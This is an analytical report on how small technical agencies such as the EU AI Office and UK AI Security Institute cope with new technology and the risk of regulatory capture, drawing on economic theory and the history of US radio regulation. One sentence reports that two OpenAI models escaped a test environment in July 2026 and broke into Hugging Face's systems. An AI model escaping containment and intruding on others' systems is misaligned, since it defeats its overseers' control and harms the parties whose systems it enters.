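# How small technical agencies cope when new technology makes them pivotal

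## Small technical agencies, new technology and the risk of capture

A small technical agency is a public office, or a unit inside a larger one, that needs specialist knowledge and has a small staff relative to the industry it deals with. Offices that allot radio frequencies or approve new kinds of aircraft are typical. Few people outside the industry ordinarily think about them. When a new technology arrives, public safety or the plans of a whole industry may depend on decisions that such an office has neither the staff nor the experience to make. It then has to acquire expertise quickly, and the firms it oversees usually have most of it.

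On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, order corrections and impose fines. These powers apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and are used in chatbots and AI agents. The Office can demand access to the models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That week its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team had 34, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

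An agency is pivotal when important public or commercial decisions depend on its judgement. A new law can make an agency pivotal, as the EU's AI Act did for the AI Office. A sudden rise in cases can do the same. When cheap drones reached the market in the 2010s, thousands of American businesses asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to fly them. An agency can also become pivotal because only its staff can judge a technology. A British minister who wants to know whether an unreleased AI model could help someone attack a power grid has few people in government to ask outside the AI Security Institute (AISI), a testing body the UK founded in 2023.

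### Four things an agency can lack

An agency in this position may lack skilled people, access to the information that firms hold, legal power, or insulation, meaning legal and budgetary protection against pressure from politicians or firms. Common forms of insulation are fixed terms for the agency's head, funds of its own and a right to publish its findings. Having one of the four does not bring the others, and a bigger budget mostly helps with the shortage of skilled people.

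AISI has staff and access but no legal power. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that it has more access to models before release than any other independent body has achieved, but that institutes of this type cannot compel access or action. AI companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time, and if one refuses to hand over a model, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. Britain is typical in this respect. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the legal texts of nineteen countries or territories and the EU, and found that lawmakers had set up almost every AI evaluation body without power to act on its findings.

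The AI Office has the opposite problem. Its legal powers are broad, but a report by the organisation Pour Demain judged its planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The law does not guarantee that an agency will be informed, either. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The companies' duties under the Act had by then applied for almost a year, but the Office's power to enforce them was still days away. The episode is therefore better evidence that duties are weak without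 enforcement than that enforcement itself is weak.

The clearest example for insulation is American and has nothing to do with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, has existed since 1914. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, in Trump v. Slaughter, that Congress may not protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal without cause. The ruling lets the president remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the 6–3 decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent. The ruling removed the FTC's insulation without immediately changing its staff or its powers over companies.

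That case is a reason to treat the four shortages separately. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring AI policies, gives oversight bodies one score for resources and expertise and another for independence and legal authority. The second score looks too coarse, because an agency can lose its independence but keep its legal authority.

Protection from dismissal is only one way to insulate an agency from outside pressure. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow, whose work Jotwell reviewed, argues that the traditional safeguards often fail to protect agencies from one-sided pressure by interest groups. She puts more weight on guaranteed funding, requirements that appointees have relevant expertise, limits on moves between agency and industry, and an agency's ability to gather and publish information on its own. These safeguards now matter more in the United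 States, though it is unclear how much a right to publish helps an official whom the president can dismiss soon afterwards.

### Capture and political control

Capture occurs when a regulated industry steers an agency's decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry's own, following the definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). The industry's role is central to this definition, so a rule that happens to suit the firms does not count as evidence of capture. Anyone who alleges capture has to give an account of the public interest that others could challenge, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and did something that plausibly caused much of it.

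Few allegations meet that standard. For decades, scholars have cited a letter from 1892 as proof that the railroads captured the new Interstate Commerce Commission. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the commission. He predicted that the commission would come round to the railroads' view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what one interested observer expected.

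The hardest part is often saying what the public interest was. Carpenter suggested in the online magazine ProMarket that one possible guide is the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works tolerably for radio or data protection, but it helps less with a body like AISI, whose testing depends on voluntary cooperation.

Capture also varies in degree. Under weak capture, the public gets less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, it would be better off if the rules were scrapped or the agency replaced. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. They also distinguish two directions of capture. Older writers worried about established firms using regulation to keep rivals out of a market, while much of the recent concern is about "corrosive" capture, in which firms get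 rules loosened or left unenforced. Critics of AI regulation tend to fear that it will keep rivals out, while its supporters tend to fear corrosive capture, so two people who both warn of "capture" may want opposite things.

Two forms of capture need no bribe or threat. Information capture is influence gained by controlling or flooding the information an agency must rely on. Cultural capture is influence gained because officials come to share the industry's outlook. Carpenter and Moss require that the industry intend its influence, which fits cultural capture awkwardly. If AI testers and AI developers think alike because they studied in the same departments and go to the same conferences, no firm has done anything, so this would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, though the effect on the agency's decisions could be the same.

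Writers also disagree about where capture ends and corruption begins. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribery, threats to block a reappointment and promises of a later job as corruption rather than capture. The broader definition of capture includes them, which is more useful for a study of agencies because the promise of a job is hard to distinguish from the mere hope of one.

Political control, in which elected leaders direct an agency's findings or staff, is distinct from capture. Much of it is legitimate, because voters never chose the agency's experts. *Agency Design and Political Control* describes careful agency design as the standard answer to how elected branches keep control of agencies. But industry may work through politicians, by persuading a minister who then pressures the agency, and capture can then look identical to political control from outside. AISI's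 mandate changed twice in fifteen months, and it is impossible to tell from that alone whether any company wanted the changes.

### Why expertise and independence pull apart

When a technology is new, most of the people who understand it work for the firms that make it. An agency that needs their knowledge can hire them, ask the firms to explain the technology, or hand part of the work to private specialists. Each option eases the shortage of skill but also gives the industry a way to influence the agency.

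Hiring leads to the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it oversees. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on regulating AI through markets, observes that the people qualified to regulate an industry are often also qualified to work in it. Pay makes this worse. Governments struggle to recruit technical specialists, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that few fields have fiercer competition for talent than AI. An official who expects to return to industry may go easy on a future employer. But a recruit from a leading company may also let the agency check claims it would otherwise have to take on trust. Economists have formally modelled both effects.

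The revolving door between regulators and industry is easy to see, but its effect on regulation is not. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications regulator that made a series of decisions friendly to industry. Just over a year later, a commissioner whose vote had been pivotal took a senior post at a regulated company. They grant that capture is plausible in this case, but compare the evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him.

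If the agency asks the firms to explain, it has to rely on the industry's account of itself. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies fast innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely. It gives AI tools as a prime example of all three.

Delegation means handing part of an agency's checking or approving to private parties under its supervision. These are often third-party auditors, who check a firm's compliance and may be chosen and paid by that firm. *Both eyes open* defends a more ambitious version, in which many private regulators compete under a public authority. It argues that a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of them at once. The paper does not claim to have solved the problem, and an obvious objection is that if companies can choose their regulator, the regulators have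 a reason to compete in leniency. The scheme then depends heavily on whether the public authority knows enough to catch lenient regulators, so the original shortage of expertise is still an obstacle.

Governments could instead separate testing from enforcement. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that institutes can work closely with AI companies because they leave regulation to other agencies. This makes the close relationship less risky, but a regulator that relies on the institute's tests still depends indirectly on the companies' willingness to be tested.

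### Radio, drones and data protection

Three earlier cases resemble AI oversight closely enough to be worth studying in detail.

US radio is the oldest case. The Radio Act of 1912, passed before broadcasting began, dealt mainly with ships and left regulation to the Secretary of Commerce. By July 1926 it was clear that the Act gave the Department of Commerce no authority to allocate frequencies, refuse licences or limit a station's power, and the airwaves fell into confusion. In February 1927 Congress created the Federal Radio Commission, which had to fit 732 broadcasting stations onto 89 wavelengths, as the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927* recounts. The case resembles AI in that an old statute did not fit a new technology, and a new office had to make technical decisions worth a great deal to the companies that understood them best.

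Drones show how a new technology can add to an agency's caseload. American aviation rules assumed a pilot on board, so for years commercial drone operators had to seek permission case by case. Flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the operator cannot see the drone directly, still needed individual approval after simpler flights no longer did. AI products are similarly developing faster than the rules for overseeing them.

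Data protection law is the area of law closest to the AI Act. Since May 2018, each EU country's data protection authority (DPA) has enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The authority in the country where a company has its European base takes the lead, which made Ireland's DPA the main supervisor of Google, Meta and Apple. Some of the same companies now answer to the AI Office. Researchers can compare the national authorities because they apply the same law but vary greatly in size.

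None of these comparisons is exact. The FAA has more than 40,000 employees, and only its drone work was thinly staffed, so the case is about a small unit within a large organization, much like the AI Office within the Commission. Most AI institutes test and advise but do not regulate, so lessons about licensing or fines may not apply to them.

The agencies also differ in who suffers when they are short of staff. Radio stations needed a licence and drone operators needed permission, so delay cost the industry money and gave it a reason to want a faster, better-staffed office. DPAs and the AI Office mostly have to act against products already on sale, so delay harms the public, and a company under investigation has little reason to want a faster process.

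### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which arrangements would invite capture if officials and firms behaved as the model assumes, but not whether they actually behave that way. Historical records cover an agency from its creation to its replacement, and sometimes include private letters that were unavailable at the time, but a single history cannot show what would have happened under a different law. Government auditors can examine an agency's files soon after events, but they mostly ask whether it met its deadlines and managed its work, and less often whether the industry swayed its judgement.

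Surveys of regulators measure shortages directly, but an agency that wants a larger budget has a motive to report a shortage. Enforcement figures are harder to slant but also harder to interpret. A low number of fines might mean that companies comply, that the agency has too few investigators, or that someone has captured it. Statistical studies compare many officials or agencies and can find patterns that aren't visible in any one case, such as a link between career moves and leniency, though the link may not be causal.

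Field experiments come closest to establishing causes. Researchers change something at random, such as who pays an auditor, and compare the results. Carpenter and Moss warn that this is usually impossible when an agency writes a rule, a legislature passes a law or a policy is enforced, so experiments tend to cover smaller and more routine parts of an agency's work. The record for AI is still short. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

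## What economic and political theory predicts

### Ageing commissions and bought rules

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave an early general account of capture in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought that American regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. Congress creates a commission in response to a long campaign against some abuse. The new commission is keen but inexperienced, and the firms it regulates have better lawyers. Then the public loses interest, and the politicians who fought for the commission turn to other things. The commission still deals with the firms constantly and needs their cooperation, and it gradually comes to think of its job as keeping the industry healthy. In old age it mainly defends existing arrangements, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

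This account doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, only that firms get more chances to put their case than anyone else does. Tai (2019), citing Bernstein among others, lists advisory committees, comments on draft rules, testimony at hearings, personal meetings and social gatherings. The theory is hard to refute, though, because a commission that is still vigorous after thirty years may just be aging slowly. Bernstein also relied on Olney's 1892 letter, which was only a prediction. If Bernstein was right, an agency's good conduct in its first few years, while the public is still watching, is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

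Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it is designed and run mainly for their benefit. He did not think a commission had to age before this happened. Industries want to use the state's power to compel. The state can give them cash, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Most industries would rather have barriers to entry than cash, because new firms would soon arrive to share the cash. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in subsidies would have been worth as much to the industry.

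Voters put up with schemes such as oil quotas because each voter loses too little money to them to justify the time it would take to learn about them. Voters also go to the polls rarely, and each vote has to cover every issue at once. The oil industry has a great deal at stake in this one policy and can offer politicians votes and money.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. The limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, since trucks competed poorly over long distances. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A legislature that cared only about protecting its roads would also have allowed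 heavier trucks on better ones, so the link with road quality does not favour Stigler's theory over its rival.

The agency itself hardly matters in this theory. Stigler thought economists who denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads might as well denounce a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than serving the carriers. On this view the commission is not favouring railroads by mistake, so better-trained staff would not help.

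Later writers have mostly found Stigler's claim too strong. The retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts how the economist Sam Peltzman kept the insight but softened the claim. Rules that improve health or safety can still favour large firms, which bear the costs of compliance more easily. For example, proving a new drug safe and effective is a heavier burden for a small innovator than for an established company.

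### How a firm buys silence

A technical agency is useful because it knows more than the politicians above it, a fact Stigler left out. Laffont and Tirole (1988) based a theory of capture on this difference in knowledge in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1991. The three parties in their model are a monopoly firm, an agency and Congress.

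The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress does not. A firm with cheap technology wants Congress to believe it is expensive, because Congress would then pay for the higher costs and the firm could keep the difference. The agency investigates and, with some probability, finds proof of the firm's true costs. Otherwise it finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof it has found and report that the search failed.

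The firm knows what the agency has found and can reward it for staying silent. Laffont and Tirole mention cash bribes but think other rewards are more common: the hope of a later job, personal friendships, an industry that refrains from criticising the agency in public, and help for the elected officials who have influence over the agency. Any of these rewards worth $1 to the agency official costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ stands for the legal risk and general inefficiency of paying someone indirectly.

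Let S be what concealment is worth to the firm, and R the extra reward that the official gets for reporting the proof. The firm cannot profitably buy silence if

R ≥ S / (1 + λ).

Suppose hiding a fact is worth $50 million to a company, and 1% of whatever it spends can reach an official as a future job. So its best offer is worth $500,000 to the official. The official will report the fact only if honesty is worth more than that to them, and few governments pay anyone that much for an accurate report.

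A government can change the other two numbers instead. If a limit on later employment halved the share that gets through, honesty would have to be worth only $250,000 to the official. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that such limits have a drawback, because people with the relevant expertise are scarce. The government can also make less depend on the report. If that reduced the value of concealment to $10 million, the official would need only $100,000.

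In the model, Congress takes this last route by weakening the incentives of a firm that claims to have high costs, so that the contract comes closer to reimbursing expenses. The firm then has less reason to cut costs, which is wasteful, but it also gains less by pretending its costs are high. Nobody pays a bribe once Congress has adjusted the rewards and the rules. The only visible effect of the threat of capture is less efficient regulation, which may cost the public a good deal even when an agency has no scandals.

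Laffont and Tirole assume that an agency's investigation budget determines its chance of finding proof. A better-funded agency therefore finds proof more often, which gives it more that a firm would pay it to hide. Giving an agency more skill without more protection makes it more useful but also more worth capturing.

The model also predicts, oddly, that influence goes to groups that benefit when Congress is ignorant, because keeping Congress ignorant is all the agency can do for anyone. When Congress is unsure of the firm's costs, it orders less output. People who live beside a polluting plant want less output, so they, like the firm, gain when the agency hides what it knows about costs. Customers want more output, so they have no reason to pay for concealment.

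These results depend on strong assumptions. Congress in the model wants only the public good, which the two economists call an oversimplification. The agency's evidence is also "hard", meaning anyone who sees it can verify it. In a variant where the firm cannot prove the key fact to Congress, the best arrangement may include side payments, with one group of customers paying the firm to tell the truth. Findings about a new technology are often a matter of judgement, so the result that well-designed rewards stop all side payments may not apply to them. Carpenter and Moss add that such models are of little help in understanding the forms of capture that matter most in policy debates.

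### Why an official would bother to learn

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency discovers information at a fixed rate. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why officials would acquire the skill this requires. They assume that learning the job takes effort and that at least part of the skill, such as mastery of an agency's records and procedures, is worthless elsewhere. They also assume that experienced officials could earn more outside government.

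Officials in their model are either "slackers", who care only about pay and effort, or "zealots", who also care about policy. Slackers will leave for the better-paid job whatever happens, so they gain nothing from the effort of learning and never learn. Zealots may learn, but only if they have some prospect of using the knowledge.

Another invented example shows why. To an official who cares about the outcome, a right decision is worth 10 and a guess is worth 5 on average, but the effort of learning enough to get it right subtracts 3. An official who is free to decide gets 10 − 3 = 7 by learning and 5 by guessing, and so chooses to learn. If the official must instead follow a fixed rule that does no better than a guess, the outcome is worth 5 either way, and learning reduces the official's total to 5 − 3 = 2. An official who does not care about policy would not learn in either case.

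Job security matters for the same reason. Suppose that learning costs 8 instead of 3. It is no longer worthwhile for a single decision, because it yields 10 − 8 = 2 and guessing yields 5. It might be worthwhile over two decisions, since the second is worth 10 if the official is still there to make it and 5 if a successor has taken over and guesses. If p is the chance of keeping the job, learning is worth 2 + 10p + 5(1 − p), or 7 + 5p, and guessing twice is worth 10. Learning is the better choice only if p is above 0.6. Gailmard and Patty prove more generally that the highest cost a zealot will bear to become an expert rises with job security.

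The legislature gives up some control over policy to get this expertise. In the model, the outcome is the policy chosen plus a random shock that only an expert can foresee. An expert with complete freedom cancels out the shock exactly, but aims for the outcome the expert prefers, not the one the legislature prefers. The legislature can either make an unbiased guess itself or accept a precise result that differs somewhat from what it wants. It grants discretion only if the uncertainty is large enough to make expertise worth the bias. Gailmard and Patty call the result "politicized competence", and find no arrangement that produces neutral experts unless officials and the legislature already want the same thing.

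Two of their results bear on recruitment. Higher government pay makes experts more likely to stay, but hiring more people who care about policy weakens each one's reason to stay, because others would look after the outcome if that person left.

Gailmard and Patty's model may not fit skills in a new technology well, since many of them are worth more outside government than in it. Gailmard and Patty accept that the ordinary labour market gives people reason to learn portable skills, so their slackers might learn these skills after all and take them when they leave. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) built a later model with the same two types. They found that an agency whose expertise has private-sector value needs quite different pay and promotion policies from one whose expertise has little such value.

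Laffont and Tirole's remedy conflicts with Gailmard and Patty's. Laffont and Tirole would make capture less profitable by letting less depend on what the agency reports, while Gailmard and Patty would encourage expertise by letting more depend on the agency's judgement. A government that cuts discretion far enough to be safe from capture may end up with an agency that has little expertise or influence.

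### Reputation as a source of independence

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter suggested a partial way out in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), arguing that an agency can earn discretion by becoming good at something, rather than relying on the legislature to grant it. Carpenter compared American departments in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and found that the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained this autonomy, while the Interior Department largely did not. Officials in the successful departments built up their abilities and became known for them among many groups. Politicians who disagreed with these officials often gave way because overruling them would have hurt the politicians politically.

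The variety of an agency's supporters matters. An agency admired only by the firms it oversees has political support but no independence from the industry. If scientists, journalists and consumer groups also respect the agency, it can turn to them when the industry complains.

Reputation might also solve part of the $500,000 problem. An official whose career depends on being right loses a lot if a concealed fact later comes out. Avoiding that loss is part of the reward for honesty, and no budget has to fund it. But a reputation takes years to build, and a new technology can make an office pivotal before it has one. An agency that guards its reputation may also become slow, because the public is more likely to notice a dangerous product the agency approved than a good one it delayed.

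### Influence without a bargain

In the models so far, the firm gives an official some reason to be lenient. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how firms can prevail even over officials determined to resist them. She studies American rulemaking, chiefly at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

An agency that proposes a rule must by law consider every comment it receives. Comments can be any length, and those who send them pay nothing towards the cost of reading them. Court rulings also encourage participants to include too much rather than too little, so the record fills with technical detail. Public-interest groups with little money cannot keep up, or cannot explain the issue to their donors, and drop out. The agency's staff are left facing one well-informed side that can credibly threaten to sue over each objection. Giving in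 on only some of those objections can be enough to tilt the final rule in that side's favour.

Wagner calls the underlying fault "filter failure", meaning that the law does nothing to make participants condense what they submit. Firms need not be plotting, because sending everything is a sensible response to the rules. But the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam recommended it as a strategy in 1978, advising interest groups to use information and lawsuits to gain control of the process.

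The risk should be highest for technical rules that few outsiders follow. Most EPA rules seem to be of this kind. Wagner cites an estimate that the agency issued about 334 rules a year in the late 1980s. She and two colleagues found that major newspapers had mentioned only about 15% of ninety standards for toxic air emissions over twenty years.

The legal scholar Steven Croley has argued that agencies can correct for one-sided information because opposing groups are quick to rebut it, and he found little or no support for the idea of information capture. Wagner answers that the opposing groups have often dropped out by then. They disagree about which groups take part, and researchers can count those groups. This debate applies less directly to an AI testing institute that depends on voluntary access, where the greater worry is that a company will supply too little information.

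Cultural capture works through what seems reasonable to officials, whereas information capture works through what they have time to read. The legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture in a 2014 chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He argued that regulators tend to agree with people they regard as their own kind (identity), people they look up to (status) and people they know (relationships). These influences matter most when the merits of a policy are hard to judge, as they usually are with a new technology. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this "creeping colonization of ideas" with the older view that some groups win because they have more at stake and organise more easily.

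Carpenter and Moss suspect that cultural capture more often loosens rules than creates barriers to entry. A whole industry can agree that regulation costs too much, but a barrier helps some of its firms and hurts others. The theory's main weakness is that an official who shares the industry's view may simply have judged its arguments sound.

### A formal role for outsiders

If firms benefit from being the only ones who deal with the regulator, one remedy is to include a third party. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed this in 1991 and called it "tripartism". They thought a regulator and a firm do best when they cooperate and the regulator punishes only a firm that cheats. But cooperation depends on a long, close relationship, which also makes capture easy. They therefore wanted to give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations, and the same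 power to take a firm to court. Groups could compete for the seat, so one that grew too friendly with the firm would risk losing it.

In the invented example, the company would now have to use the same $50 million to silence both the official and the group's representative. If 1% of what it spends on each person reaches them, honesty has to be worth only $250,000 to each, rather than $500,000 to the official alone.

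A group might have its own reasons to stay silent, like the residents beside the polluting plant. In Laffont and Tirole's main model, better organisation among outside groups always lowers welfare because it adds another party willing to pay for concealment. They note that the result may reverse if consumers act as watchdogs who bring information and check the agency. The proposal thus depends on whether the group gains from disclosure and whether it can afford to take part. Wagner's groups had the right to take part but lacked the money to use it. A hostile group could also do harm by breaking up cooperation that was serving the public well.

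### Proving capture

Any of these theories can make a suspicious outcome look like capture. Carpenter and Moss's test guards against this mistake, mainly by requiring evidence that the industry meant to shift policy and helped cause the shift.

Carpenter and Moss think the now defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, comes closest to passing the test for regulatory capture. Stigler observed that the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. At Senate hearings in 1975, Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, said that regulatory agencies had generally used their broad discretion in favour of the firms they regulated. Even so, Carpenter and Moss find no firm proof that the airlines' own actions caused the board's policy.

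Much of the academic literature skips that step and argues from outcomes alone. Stigler recommended this in 1975, writing that one should deduce a regulation's intended effects from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves income around, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in factories. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia, broad public support, or the difficulty of changing any American law would also explain their silence. Carpenter has also shown mathematically that a regulator nobody has captured can still make decisions that protect particular firms. It might, for instance, approve products faster from companies whose earlier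 products it has examined.

This objection is sound, but the test has a cost, which Carpenter and Moss accept: it will miss some real capture. It is likely to miss the kind that Laffont and Tirole describe, since an official who keeps quiet in the hope of a job leaves no letter for historians to find. It is more practical to ask whether agencies behave as each theory predicts, and to keep the verdict of capture for cases with documents. The main predictions that evidence can check are these:

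- If Bernstein is right, an agency's decisions move towards the industry as public attention fades. An agency that stayed strict for decades in obscurity would count against the theory.
- If Stigler is right, established firms will seek rules that keep out users of a new technology, and will usually get them.
- Laffont and Tirole's model implies that officials with good prospects in the industry go easier on it than their colleagues do, especially when a firm has much to hide. Private auditors whom the firm pays should likewise report fewer violations than auditors with a neutral paymaster.
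- Gailmard and Patty's model implies that expertise builds up where officials have secure jobs and real influence over decisions. Where officials lack either, higher pay alone should not produce it.
- On Carpenter's account, an agency with a strong reputation among varied groups should withstand political attack better than one whose support comes mainly from industry.
- Wagner's argument implies that technical rules drift towards the side that submits more material, even when the officials have no ties to it.
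- Kwak's argument implies that officials who share the industry's background and social circle lean towards it even with no job in prospect. This is the hardest prediction to check, because honest persuasion would look much the same.
- Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal implies stricter enforcement where outside groups can see the evidence, can afford to use it and can go to court. A seat at the table without these should change little.

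## Historical records of US radio regulation, 1912 to 1934

### A law written for ships

In 1912 radio was used mostly for telegraph messages between ships and the shore. The Radio Act of that year directed the Secretary of Commerce to license private operators, free of charge. It gave no operator a frequency of its own, since there seemed to be room for everybody. Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations (Hazlett 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*). The Commerce Department had put them all on one wavelength and left them to divide the hours among themselves.

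Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce and an engineer by training, tried to limit the number of licences. In 1923 he refused one to Intercity Radio because he thought the airwaves had no room left, and the company sued. The Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia ruled that he had to license anyone who met the requirements in the statute, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts. He could still choose the wavelength and hours that would cause the least interference.

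Hoover's small radio staff kept control for three more years, mainly because broadcasters wanted it to. From 1922 to 1925 he held an annual national radio conference where officials, companies and amateurs discussed what the rules should be. In 1923 the department opened about 70 channels and gave the clearest ones to large companies such as AT&T and RCA. When the channels filled up, it stopped issuing licences, despite the court's ruling. Anyone who wanted to start broadcasting then had to buy an existing station, and the department let the buyer take over its channel along with the equipment. Station prices rose quickly, and in 1926 RCA paid AT&T $1 million for the New York station WEAF, including $800,000 for its channel.

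Hoover asked Congress for a proper law throughout this period. He recalled in his memoirs that members kept telling him a law was unnecessary because the voluntary system was working well.

Hoover's system of assigning wavelengths and hours stopped working when Zenith, a radio manufacturer, refused to comply. Hoover had limited Zenith's station to two hours a week, and the company began using a wavelength he had not assigned to it. In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois held that he had no authority to impose such conditions. Hoover did not appeal. He asked the acting attorney general, William Donovan, for an opinion, and on 8 July Donovan agreed with the court. From then on any licensed station could choose its own wavelength, power and hours.

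By the following spring, 129 stations were broadcasting between the regular channels, and each spoiled reception on three frequencies at once. One official said the noise might make listeners think they had bought a peanut roaster instead of a radio. Another 41 stations were on or overlapping the six channels reserved for Canada.

Hoover could have done more to prevent this. Nearly all the broadcasters urged him to organise a voluntary truce, but he refused, and he held no radio conference in 1926. Hazlett concludes that he let the confusion grow in order to force Congress to act, and officials in his own department said they welcomed the Zenith ruling for that reason. The evidence shows that Hoover saw how useful the interference was, but not that he wanted it. His office had governed the industry by consent, and it lost control as soon as one firm found it worthwhile to go to court.

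### A commission without a budget

President Coolidge signed a new Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created the Federal Radio Commission, with one member from each of five geographical zones. The Commission could assign frequencies, transmitting power and hours, and could refuse a licence, all powers that Hoover had lacked. Its only guide was the phrase "public interest, convenience, or necessity", which Congress took from public utility law. Congress expected the job to take a year, after which the Commerce Department would resume licensing and the Commission would hear appeals.

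Congress gave the Commission no money. It also confirmed only three of Coolidge's five nominees in the first year, and the commissioners had to do their own clerical work, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*. They first met on 15 March 1927 and worked in rooms Hoover lent them, according to the Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1927).

The Commission then lost three members. John Dillon died on 8 October, Henry Bellows resigned on 31 October, and the chairman, Admiral William Bullard, died on 24 November. For several months Eugene Sykes, a judge from Mississippi, was the only remaining commissioner whom the Senate had confirmed. The Senate confirmed four more members on 30 March 1928.

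The Federal Radio Commission had $102,186 for the year to June 1928, according to its *Second Annual Report* (1928), and $50,000 of that came from the Commerce Department's funds for enforcing the wireless laws. It spent $92,545, nine-tenths of it on salaries. The channel that RCA had bought with WEAF was worth almost eight times the Commission's annual budget, and the Commission had about 90 channels to assign. The Commission had no legal division until 25 June 1928 and no regular engineering division until 1 August. At the end of September it had 57 employees.

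At first, the Commission gave nearly all its attention to broadcasting. It simply extended the existing licences for ships, amateurs and telegraph companies, and it adopted almost no general policies for these services until late spring 1928. Bullard and Dillon had handled these services because they knew the most about them, and their deaths made the neglect worse.

In March 1928 Congress extended the Commission's authority for a year and set every commissioner's term to end on 23 February 1929. By 1929 Sykes was the only one of the original five still serving. The Commission's authority became permanent only in 1930. In 1932 the Commission absorbed the Commerce Department's Radio Division, and in 1934 Congress replaced the Commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

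### Where the expertise came from

Since the Commission couldn't hire engineers, it borrowed them. The most important was J. H. Dellinger, who ran the radio section of the Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. He advised the Commission informally for more than a year before becoming its chief engineer for a limited period. The Navy lent two officers, the Army lent one, and the Justice Department lent a lawyer. Professors and consulting engineers served as temporary advisers, and a committee of the Institute of Radio Engineers drew up proposals.

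This was a sensible way around the problem Gailmard and Patty identified, that officials with insecure jobs have little reason to learn. Dellinger and the officers had secure careers elsewhere in government, had already acquired their skills there, and did not work for broadcasters. But there were few experts, so the same people filled several roles. John Hogan, a consulting engineer from New York, advised the Commission and testified before it in July 1928 on how many stations the country could hold, so the analysis he sent Dellinger in September supporting the new plan was hardly an outside check.

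The Federal Radio Commission held public hearings, starting two weeks after its first meeting. It listed 46 participants, including representatives of General Electric, Westinghouse, AT&T, the National Broadcasting Company and the National Association of Broadcasters, along with three educators, one trade unionist and one lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. They opposed widening the broadcast band to fit in more stations, and on 5 April 1927, four days after the hearings ended, the Commission announced that it would not widen it.

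The commissioners' own travels were similarly slanted toward broadcasters. Harold Lafount toured the western states for several weeks in the winter of 1927–28, covering 8,206 miles. He was conscientious, and the stations were his main concern, but he interviewed 769 people from broadcasting stations and only 141 listeners.

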